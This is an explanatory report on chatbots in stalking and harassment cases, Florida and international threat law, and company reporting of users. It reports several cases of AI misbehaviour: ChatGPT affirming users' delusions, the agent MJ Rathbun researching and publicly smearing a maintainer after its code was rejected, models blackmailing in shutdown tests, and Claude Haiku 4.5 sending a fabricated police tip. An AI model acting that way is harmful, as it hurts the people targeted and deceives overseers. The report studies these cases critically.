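In one of the ten or more cases that Harrison Dupré identified, the unwanted contact came from affection rather than a grievance. A woman who believed she had godlike powers sent streams of messages to a couple she barely knew, convinced that they had all met in past lives. When the couple did not respond, ChatGPT wrote that people avoided her because she was "undeniably right". As with Doe's "weaponized concern", the model presented a sign that something was wrong as evidence that the user was correct.

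The fiancé with the screenshots is a useful comparison with Dadig because, as far as his partner knew, he had no history of delusions or violence. He used ChatGPT for business tasks until mid-2024, when the couple began having problems and he turned to it for "therapy". She says he later pushed her to the ground several times and punched her once.

Harrison Dupré went looking for cases like these, so they can't show how often chatbots contribute to stalking. About one in five women and one in ten men are stalked at some point in their lives, and as more people use chatbots, more stalkers will too, even if the chatbots have no effect on them. But Underwood, the psychologist at the National Stalking Clinic, says chatbots are appearing in more stalking and harassment cases. He thinks they return a user's ideas "amped up".

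### What a model could notice

A model in a long conversation with a stalker often has more evidence than the wording of the latest request, but nearly every warning sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a diagnosis or score for someone who isn't present | Doe's twelve-part rating | A worried sister wants to understand her brother's behaviour |
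| The same person is the subject of dozens of requests | The series of reports on Doe | A victim is keeping a record for court |
| The user wants to send accusations to the person's employer or family | The reports sent to Doe's managers and parents | A victim is warning her workplace about a stalker |
| The user treats silence or concern as proof of guilt | The couple who didn't reply | Abusers do sometimes pretend to be concerned |
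| People close to the user say he needs help | Doe's advice in July 2025 | Abusers often tell their victims that they are mad |
| The user wants to disguise a message | The encoded message to Doe's family | Programmers encode text every day |

The encoded message is the easiest of these to judge. Doe alleges that on 31 December 2025 her former partner had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits. The sentence said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. He allegedly sent the result to her and her relatives and told them to have an AI decode it. OpenAI generally lets its models transform text that the user supplies, but the model can read what it is encoding, and a sentence about a named woman who may be dead deserves more attention than a line of code.

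The other signs are useful mainly in combination. One request for help understanding a difficult former partner is ordinary, but the situation is very different when a man who says helicopters are following him asks for a fifth scored report on the same woman, intended for her managers. A model with access to earlier conversations could recognise the pattern without asking the user to prove his innocence, so it could still follow OpenAI's instruction to assume good intent at the start.

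A model that notices the pattern can still continue the conversation. It could point out that it has heard only the man's account, decline to write the report, and offer to help him describe his own feelings or find someone to talk to. It could also stop confirming that he is sane, which it cannot judge. He might well go to another chatbot, but he would at least have heard some disagreement.

### The risk of failing real victims

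Victims of abuse also describe a cruel partner and ask for help writing down what happened. They may return to the subject often, because a court will want a record of repeated conduct. They may be angry, confused about dates or unable to prove anything. If a model responds with suspicion, it repeats what some of them have already heard from the abuser and perhaps the police.

A badly designed rule could easily hurt a victim. Doe's lawyers suggest that OpenAI could have made the model decline to write characterisations of real, named individuals. Under that rule, ChatGPT would have refused to help Doe write her email to OpenAI, in which she named her former partner, called him a stalker, described his beliefs as "reality-distorting" and asked the company to act against him.

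A narrower rule against diagnoses and scores would hinder a victim much less. A police officer or judge needs to know what her stalker did, when he did it and who saw it. The model can put her messages in order, separate what she saw from what she suspects and leave her own words intact, all without diagnosing him with a personality disorder. A stalker could get the same help, but his chronology would plainly be his own account, and other people could check its dates and events.

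Victims also ask whether what is happening to them is abuse, and the model shouldn't avoid the question. It can explain that reading a partner's messages and controlling her money are common forms of coercive control, and that her situation sounds dangerous if it is as she describes. That "if" matters little to a victim who knows what happened to her, but a man who wants to show the answer to his former girlfriend's parents would find it less useful than a score of 26%.

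Always believing the person who reports abuse would also be unsafe. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. A model given a sincere but false account of abuse could still explain how to leave safely, which would also be the right advice if the account were true.

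Sometimes only the person a user is describing can correct the user's story, as Doe tried to do when she wrote to OpenAI. A developer that accepts such complaints also has to expect false ones, because a stalker could try to get his victim's account closed by accusing her of harassment. The developer can check the accused person's conversations before acting. If Doe's description is accurate, a check in her case would have found the reports with her name on them.

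## Threats typed to a chatbot, and what the law counts as a threat

Doe accuses OpenAI of doing too little about a dangerous user. In two Florida cases from 2026, AI companies reported users to the authorities on their own initiative. The man OpenAI reported was also harassing the woman he wrote about, while the woman Anthropic reported may have told nobody except the chatbot.

### Darren Zhou

Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in West Palm Beach, started writing to ChatGPT about a former girlfriend in March 2026, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. He told the chatbot that month that he intended to kill her, according to court records described in IBTimes UK's *If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can*. He wrote about waiting in her gym's car park with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. He also wrote about kidnapping and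 rape, and later began to threaten her family too.

After she blocked him, he also sent her sexual and threatening messages from phone numbers generated by apps. She kept screenshots but did not report the messages at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder*.

OpenAI alerted the FBI in May, and the FBI gave the local sheriff's office about two months of Zhou's messages. Detectives compared them with the anonymous messages the woman had saved and found details that pointed to Zhou, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). They arrested him on 29 May, six days after the FBI's tip.

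On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison. Judge Scott Suskauer gave him eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor, and "withheld adjudication", which in Florida means Zhou has no formal conviction. The judge accepted the deal only after the former girlfriend agreed to it. Zhou had told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer said he owned none and had no criminal record.

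It isn't publicly known what first drew OpenAI's attention to the account, or why the alert came in May even though Zhou had been writing about murder since March. The records the deputies received contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it is unclear whether the chatbot tried to dissuade him.

### Carli Heller

Heller, a 30-year-old from Bonita Springs, allegedly told Claude early on 26 September 2026 that she was about to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At about 1 a.m. the next day, according to Asianet Newsable, someone using the same account wrote that this was the "last chance" and mentioned a new gun.

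The arrest report gives a rough outline of Anthropic's review. Constantin (2026) explains in *You are never truly anonymous* that Anthropic's software looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content. It passed these messages to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained Heller at home without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said Heller later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

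Court records list a felony charge against Heller, filed on 30 September under section 836.10 of the Florida Statutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Zhou was charged with making written threats under the same section, but Heller's charge concerns a threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, as Dellinger (2026) notes in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. No plea or verdict appears to have been publicly reported yet.

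The published accounts mention no message from Heller to the sheriff's office. By contrast, a Kissimmee man allegedly sent death threats and a school bomb threat to a sheriff's official email address that November, according to CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*. He has pleaded not guilty. If he did send those emails, they clearly had a human audience.

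### Drafting a threat, announcing a plan and venting

Some people who type violent words to a chatbot are drafting a threat. A man fighting his former wife for custody of their son, for example, might ask for a text message that will scare her into dropping the case. The message does its harm when she reads it. The model can refuse to write it, but if the man sends a threat anyway, he is responsible for it even if a chatbot chose the words.

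He might instead write that he will be outside his former wife's office on Friday with a knife. Refusing achieves little because he isn't asking for any text. The model can urge him to get help, but she may be safe only if someone warns her or stops him. Prosecutors generally can't charge him with attempted murder until he takes a substantial step towards killing her, such as driving to the office with the knife. Until then, his messages are mainly evidence of his intent.

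Or he might come home from a bad hearing and write that he could kill her. Most people who say this are venting. A visit from armed police could make his situation worse and lead him to stop talking about his anger.

The sentence alone often doesn't show which of these he is doing. A plan is more likely if he mentions a date, a place or a weapon, and his behaviour outside the chat can also point to one. A deputy who read Zhou's messages described them as "rehearsal and planning" rather than vague outbursts, and the woman's screenshots showed that he was still pursuing her. Heller's messages are harder to interpret. In the first, she said she would attack immediately, but she was still writing to Claude about 20 hours later, which suggests she hadn't meant it literally. However, she also mentioned a new gun, which gave the reviewers a good reason to worry.

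### True threats and *Counterman v. Colorado*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of violent talk, but not true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man told an anti-war rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court held that this was crude political exaggeration, not a true threat. His listeners had laughed, and he had said he would refuse to join the army.

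For decades afterwards, courts disagreed about whether the speaker's state of mind mattered. The Supreme Court ruled on the question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met. She never replied, and when she blocked him he opened new accounts. Some messages were banal, others suggested that he was watching her, and a few told her to die. Whalen became afraid to go out alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking, and he received four and a half years in prison. The Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

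The Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that this was not enough. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion accepted that a statement can be a threat whatever its author intended, because the fear depends on what the words convey to the person who receives them. But if the state can punish people for misjudging how others will react, cautious people will also avoid lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The Office of the Public Defender, Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Kagan lists reasons for such caution, including uncertainty about where the line is and the cost of a court case. Prosecutors must therefore prove something about what the speaker was thinking, to leave a margin of safety for lawful speech.

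The Court settled on recklessness, which means that the speaker was aware others could regard his statements as threatening violence and made them anyway. Under this standard, a man who sends an ambiguous text such as "See you on Friday. You won't enjoy it." is reckless only if he was aware that it could be read as a threat of violence.

| State of mind | What the sender thinks | Enough under *Counterman*? |
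|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants her to fear violence | Yes |
| Knowledge | He knows she will read it as a threat of violence | Yes |
| Recklessness | He realises she may well read it that way and sends it regardless | Yes |
| Negligence | The possibility never occurs to him, though it would to a reasonable person | No |

Kagan thought requiring purpose would protect slightly more speech but make too many real threats impossible to punish. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, would have kept the reasonable-person test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough for a stalking case like Counterman's, but wanted a stricter test for other threats. She worried that a teenager could go to prison for sending a friend violent song lyrics.

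The drawback for victims is that a deluded stalker may sincerely believe his messages are welcome. Prosecutors can counter this by showing that someone told him they were not. Zhou's former girlfriend had repeatedly asked him to stop and then blocked him. Chatbot records may also help, because a man who asks ChatGPT whether a message will frighten a woman and then sends it can hardly claim he was unaware of the risk.

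Stalking laws also let prosecutors rely on repeated conduct as well as the content of any one message. In Florida, a person commits stalking by wilfully, maliciously and repeatedly following, harassing or cyberstalking someone, and a credible threat makes it aggravated stalking. Zhou's repeated contact with the woman therefore mattered whether or not his chats with ChatGPT were legally threats. *Counterman* doesn't clearly settle what prosecutors must prove when a stalking charge rests on the number of unwanted messages rather than on threats in them.

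### Whether a message that only a company reads can be a threat

Florida's statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or carry out a mass shooting. The law applies if the threat is sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Under the older version in Justia's *2019 Florida Statutes* (2019), a threat to kill had to reach the intended victim or a relative, a condition legislators removed in 2021.

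The phrase "may be viewed" helps the prosecution in a case like Heller's, because Claude runs on Anthropic's computers and the company's staff can read flagged conversations, as they did in this case. Florida courts have also accepted that a threat can have an indirect audience. In 2013, an appeal court treated a Facebook post as "sent" even though the woman it threatened had only heard about it from another relative (Insurance Journal, 2013). In a later case, a boy sent a friend a photograph of himself in a mask with what looked like a gun, captioned "Don't go to school tomorrow". The appeal court found no violation of his right to free speech.

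But these people all intended somebody to see what they wrote. If a company's technical ability to read a file is enough, a furious diary entry in an online document could be a felony, which the legislators probably didn't intend. The statute also exempts companies from liability if they merely carry or store other people's messages. That fits the idea that these companies aren't the audience, though it doesn't prove it.

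The harder problem for the prosecution is proving the writer's state of mind. According to a legal note by the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, an appeal court held in *T.R.W. v. State* (February 2023) that the writer must intend the message as a threat or know that others will view it as one. That is stricter than the recklessness test the US Supreme Court adopted four months later in *Counterman*. States can demand more than recklessness because *Counterman* sets only a constitutional minimum.

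Someone who believes that only software will read her words doesn't intend to frighten a person and doesn't know that one will read them. Anthropic's privacy policy mentions disclosure to the police, but a user who never opened it has been careless at most, and carelessness isn't enough even under *Counterman*. The prosecution would have a better case if the user knew about human review or was deliberately addressing the reviewers. The phrase "last chance" in the second message attributed to Heller sounds as if she was addressing someone, though it may only have been Claude.

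Venting is not an automatic defence. In a case reported by the Florida District Court of Appeal (2020), a girl identified as N.D. wrote that she would blow up the police department. She argued that the statute did not distinguish real threats from venting, but the court upheld its use against her. In T.R.W.'s case, as described by the Florida District Court of Appeal (2023), the trial court ruled that prosecutors don't have to show that the writer meant to carry out the threat.

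Florida's public defenders have argued that the statute is too broad to be constitutional. In the case of Illiana Grigoriou, who had texted threats to someone over one day, they pointed out that its literal wording covers video gamers who threaten to kill their opponents and anyone who forwards a bomb threat to the police. An appeal court rejected the argument in January 2025, relying on an earlier ruling that the law applies only to threats of violence. The state's supreme court declined to review the case that November.

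None of these decisions settles whether a message typed only to a chatbot can legally count as a threat. Zhou's guilty plea doesn't settle it either, because he had also sent threats to the woman. On the published facts, a charge based only on diary-like messages to Claude seems weak, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that the writer expected a human to read them.

Past use of the statute by the Lee County Sheriff's Office is a reason to take this seriously. McArthur (2022) reports in *Felony or free speech* that the statute had led to the arrest of at least two dozen children in the county since the start of 2020. One of them, Daniel Marquez, was at the end of fifth grade, about 10 or 11 years old, and had texted a friend.

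### Britain and the European Union

The UK's closest equivalent is section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024. It makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends someone who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about whether they will. Serious harm includes serious injury, rape and serious financial loss. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

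As in Florida, the frightened reader need not be the target of the threat, so an Anthropic reviewer could in principle count as that reader. But the prosecution must prove at least that the writer knew there was a risk of frightening a reader, and someone who thought she was writing a private diary would probably not be guilty. The section also leaves out a good deal of abuse. It might not cover the hundreds of people who told Jess Phillips that they "would not" rape her, because the literal meaning of their messages is the opposite of a threat.

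The European Union's directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence, adopted in May 2024, comes closer to covering a campaign. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law. Its article on cyber harassment requires them to criminalise several kinds of conduct, including:

- repeated online threats, at least threats to commit crimes, that are likely to make the target seriously fear for their own safety or that of their dependants;
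- joining others in publicly threatening or insulting someone online, when this is likely to cause serious psychological harm;
- publishing someone's personal details without consent in order to incite others to cause them physical or serious psychological harm.

The second item is close to the pile-on offence that the Law Commission declined to recommend in England, and the third covers malicious doxxing. A separate article covers cyberstalking, defined as repeated or continuous surveillance through technology. Despite the directive's title, its definition of a victim includes people of any gender. The directive would have little bearing on a case like Heller's, because the harassment must be directed at a person, and a private chat with a model doesn't frighten anyone until someone else reads it.

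### What treaties cover

Treaties bind governments, so a victim normally can't use one to sue or prosecute a harasser. But a treaty can require a government to have adequate laws.

The broadest provision is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. It entitles people to legal protection against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, family, home and correspondence, and against unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation. The UN committee that oversees the treaty says this includes protection from private individuals as well as officials. But the article doesn't define harassment or require states to make it a crime. It can also support the case against monitoring chatbot conversations, since a government that encouraged companies to read users' private messages would be interfering with privacy.

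The Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention of 2011 requires countries that join to criminalise psychological violence through coercion or threats, and stalking, which it defines as repeated threatening conduct that makes someone fear for their safety. A campaign entirely by email can qualify. However, the convention is about violence against women and domestic violence, and the United States hasn't joined it.

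The International Labour Organization's Convention 190, adopted in 2019, covers violence and harassment in the world of work, including work-related messages sent by phone or computer. Its definition includes single incidents and economic harm. It clearly covers a nurse whose manager repeatedly sends her abusive messages, and governments must also take account of abuse by outsiders such as patients.

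These treaties leave a large gap. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to send his retired neighbour fifty insulting letters after a dispute over a hedge. The men aren't related, the dispute isn't about work, and the abuse isn't based on sex. Article 17 gives the retired man a general claim to legal protection, but no widely adopted treaty specifically requires his country to criminalise the letters. National law determines whether the neighbour has committed an offence and, if the neighbour lives abroad, whether police there will help.

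### When companies tell the police

The companies' published thresholds are higher than their thresholds for refusing a request. As of 2025, OpenAI's published threshold is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

Anthropic describes its threshold for disclosure in several ways. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its support pages, as Dellinger quotes them, are narrower and refer to an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". Its report on government requests refers to a danger of death or serious physical injury. That wording resembles the emergency exception in the US law on stored communications, though it isn't obvious that the law treats a chatbot as a communications service.

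A threshold based on imminence can miss someone who talks about violence long before acting. OpenAI's safety team flagged a user's conversations about gun violence before that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), the company didn't tell the police because the conversations didn't meet its threshold. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company had identified the account eight months before the attack.

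Lowering the threshold would expose more people to police visits over things they never meant anyone to read. People tell chatbots about rage and suicidal feelings partly because they think nobody is listening. If they learn that what they type on a bad night can lead to a felony charge, some will stop, including some whom a calm conversation might have helped. Kagan worried about the same chilling effect, but here it begins with a company's private rules. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, generally doesn't stop a company from searching its own records and volunteering what it finds. Detectives in the Kissimmee case had already seen the threats when they asked Google for data, whereas in Heller's case both the suspicion and the data came from Anthropic.

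The case of Zhou's former girlfriend shows why victims may want companies to report anyway. She had screenshots but could not have known that he was describing to a chatbot how he would kill her outside her gym. OpenAI had those descriptions but presumably couldn't see that he was still texting her from new numbers. The police could not assess the danger properly until they had both the screenshots and the descriptions.

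Even therapists can't always keep a patient's threat secret, though their patients have a much stronger claim to confidentiality than chatbot users do. In California's *Tarasoff* case (1976), a patient told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim. The facts also suggest that telling the police may not be enough if nobody warns the person in danger.

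Some of the conflict comes from treating a report and a prosecution as the same thing. Anthropic's reviewers had two messages, a named target and a mention of a new gun, and asking someone to check on Heller seems defensible even if she was only venting. Convicting her of a felony would require a much higher standard of proof. Tom's Hardware describes another case, in which a San Francisco user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat in August 2026 and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who neither arrested nor charged him.

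The public can't easily judge whether the companies have set their thresholds well, because it mostly hears about reports that lead to an arrest. Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 list no emergency requests from law enforcement, but they don't count the reports the company makes on its own initiative. Publishing that number, along with how often the police found a real danger, would let people compare how many reports involve cases like Zhou's and how many involve people who were only using the chatbot as a diary.

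## An AI agent's attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an angry post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner says nobody told it to do this, so the case may differ from the earlier ones, in which a person either wrote the abuse or asked a model for it.

### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change by sending a "pull request" through GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and volunteers decide whether to accept it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had caused a surge in poor contributions. The project therefore required a person who understood the code to take part in each contribution.

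MJ Rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places and reported a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the request on 10 February, noting that Rathbun's website identified Rathbun as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors. He later explained that the project sets aside some easy tasks for beginners to learn on, and that he had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to do it.

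About half an hour later, according to the blogger DeepakNess, the agent replied with a link to its own website and the words "Judge the code, not the coder." The linked post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that AI threatened him and wrote that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had also searched the web for personal information about him and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this".

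The agent went through most of the steps of a harassment campaign in about two hours, then published a log of the episode. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists a search of Shambaugh's past contributions under the comment "Research the target" and describes the post in a section headed "Counterattack". After publishing the post, the agent commented with a link, found that the address was wrong and posted the comment again. Its recorded lessons included "Research is weaponizable", and its first next step was to monitor whether Shambaugh responded.

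Shambaugh replied in the discussion that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, but that he would extend the agent some grace. The next day the agent, Rathbun, posted an apology that began "I crossed a line", according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). The Register also reported that someone had taken down the original post, but Shambaugh later wrote that it stayed up after the apology. Rathbun did not attack anyone else and kept sending code to other projects.

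### The owner's instructions

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to accounts, tools and a schedule. The programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project. It took its present name on 29 January 2026, less than two weeks before the attack, according to *ASTELD* (2026). *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, works with any company's model and stores its data locally. Because there was no central server, no single company could see or stop everything Rathbun did.

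The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The owner had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but not other people's. The agent used models from several companies in rotation. Scheduled tasks prompted it to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, write code, send pull requests and answer comments. It also kept a blog so that the owner could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

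The owner's messages to Rathbun were mostly five to ten words long. When Rathbun reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading the post in advance. After hearing about the angry reaction, the owner supposedly wrote only "you should act more professional". The owner then left the agent running until six days after the post and has not explained why. The owner's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional and began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

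OpenClaw agents have a personality file, called SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session because they otherwise remember nothing from the previous one. The file works much like a system prompt, except that the agent can rewrite it. The default version encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and it includes the line "You're becoming someone." Rathbun's version instead said "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also included "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't stand down", the latter with an instruction to push back against bullying by humans or AI. The only real restraint was a rule against leaking private material or being "an asshole".

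Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary. It contained no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people often need to make a model misbehave. The line "Don't stand down" could easily have led the agent to fight over a closed pull request, much as a few lines about tone seem to have made Grok less restrained. But nobody appears to have published tests that remove parts of Rathbun's file to see what changes, like the ones xAI ran on Grok's instructions.

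### Whether the owner ordered the post

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each. They are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; long posts written too quickly for a person; the owner's account and the personality file; the apology, which a troll would be unlikely to write |
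| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could message the agent at any time, took six days to come forward and may have made up the file |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No known earlier attack of this type; a study's estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The 75% covers a range of possibilities. At one end, the owner wrote a combative personality file and didn't watch what happened. The misspellings in "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" suggest a human author. At the other end, the agent itself gradually made the file more combative. The owner doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared, and says the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably in between.

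The 59-hour run is good evidence against the third explanation. Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that Rathbun was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that it published the attack eight hours into the run. A person could hardly have kept that up alone. But the run does little to help us choose between the first two explanations, because an owner can send an agent a one-sentence instruction at any point and leave it running. The style of the posts also suggests that a model wrote them, but it doesn't show what prompted the model to do so.

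Some of the remaining evidence is unreliable. The owner has an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Rathbun later commented that the advice not to waste time arguing came only after the incident, which fits the owner's story. But the same comment implied that it had deployed itself, and a model's account of its own history is no better evidence than Grok's explanation of its "woke filters".

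Sceptics gave more weight to the possibility that a person directed the attack. Before the owner came forward, 404 Media argued in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could tell whether Rathbun was autonomous or a person pretending to be an AI. Willison (2026) thought in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that an owner could also prompt it to do so while staying in full control. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that we can't call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

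A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signs as Évelyne thought the attack was too different in tone from the rest of Rathbun's blog. She suspected that the owner had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and retaliated under the agent's name. This is possible, but the personality file, if genuine, also explains the change of tone fairly well, since an agent told never to stand down would sound different after a rejection. The owner's complete message history would probably settle the question, but the owner hasn't published it.

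Shambaugh argues that whether the agent's owner ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either someone has a tool that makes personal attacks easy and hard to trace, or the software attacks people without being told to. The next target suffers the same post either way, but the answer matters more for prevention. An owner who ordered the attack is an ordinary harasser with a new tool, and a model could have refused the order. Refusing orders would not prevent an attack that the owner never requested.

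### Accusations nobody requested

Refusal rules usually apply to requests, and "respond how you want" is a harmless request. OpenAI's default against abuse would still rule out the attack, because an instruction to have strong opinions is far from an explicit request for abuse. But the public doesn't know which company's model wrote the post. Most of the refusal tests described earlier also start with a harmful instruction, so a model could do well on them and still write a post like this one.

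The other two safeguards were unlikely to work. The post contained no slurs or threats for a filter to catch. The rotation also weakened account monitoring, because one company's model might have researched Shambaugh while another's wrote about him.

Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. A commenter called "ag" replied that someone who wanted a manipulative hit piece would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. The commenter is probably right that the models would comply with this request more often, because wanting to complain about unfair treatment is legitimate.

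The owner was in the best position to prevent the attack. Two other commenters, both building agent software, argue that an agent should not be able to publish without approval, whatever its personality file contains. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of an agent that works unattended, but an owner could require approval only for posts about a named person. Under that rule, Rathbun would have gone on fixing code, and its attack would have remained a draft unless the owner approved it.

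Shambaugh linked his case to Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which models facing shutdown in a fictional company threatened to reveal an employee's affair. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score in that evaluation.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October 2026. On 18 July the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a form for tips. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, in which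 Claude claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene.

The tip named nobody, so it was neither harassment nor a smear. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that the page contained no description for anyone to match and that Claude left the fields for a name and contact details blank. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). But Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If the model had named a real neighbour, a false accusation of murder could have stayed in police records for more than two months before anyone knew a machine had made it up.

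### What was true in the post

The main complaint in Rathbun's post was accurate. Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code because an AI agent had sent it. People can fairly debate whether a project should judge code only on its merits. One reader of Shambaugh's blog politely argued that it should, writing that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the whole drama. The maintainers later found technical grounds, deciding that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth making.

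In the post, Rathbun complained that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from Shambaugh and rejected a 36% one from an AI, which makes Shambaugh look like he was protecting his record from a rival. This was misleading because the post omitted the purpose of the task, which was to give a beginner something to learn on. The agent's log includes Shambaugh's comment that the issue was for human contributors, so the agent had at least part of his explanation when it wrote the attack.

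Rathbun then guessed at a different motive, claiming that Shambaugh had seen the code, wondered what his own value was and "lashed out". It summed this up as "insecurity, plain and simple". A list of his past contributions could not show that. People often guess at each other's motives, but a reader might reasonably assume that an author who writes with such certainty knows something about the man.

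Shambaugh also says the post presented "hallucinated details as truth", meaning details the model had made up. Such details would be the clearest sign of a smear, but his four posts about the case don't list them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* mentions only that the post included claims he disputed.

The choice of audience also counts against the post. An aggrieved contributor could have asked the other maintainers to reconsider the decision, as the tenant in the earlier example wrote to his landlord. Rathbun instead published a post with Shambaugh's name in the headline, where anyone could read it. The post combined a reasonable complaint about a policy with a personal attack on a private individual, and the attack was a smear to the extent that it presented guesses and inventions as fact. It was barely harassment in the ordinary sense, because the agent apologised within about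 a day and didn't attack Shambaugh's character again.

### Readers and reporters

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. His estimate is informal, and some of those commenters may simply have disagreed with the project's policy. But it fits his explanation that the post was emotionally compelling and that hardly anyone has time to check every claim they read.

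He was also unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might turn up at his house. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites, and he could spend several hours that day writing a reply. The experience would be much harder for someone who found such a post about herself while looking for a job and didn't know what OpenClaw was.

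Shambaugh worried that other AI systems would read the attack and repeat it, for example when an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant. Within days, on 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case that attributed quotations to his blog that he had never written. His site blocks AI tools, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page.

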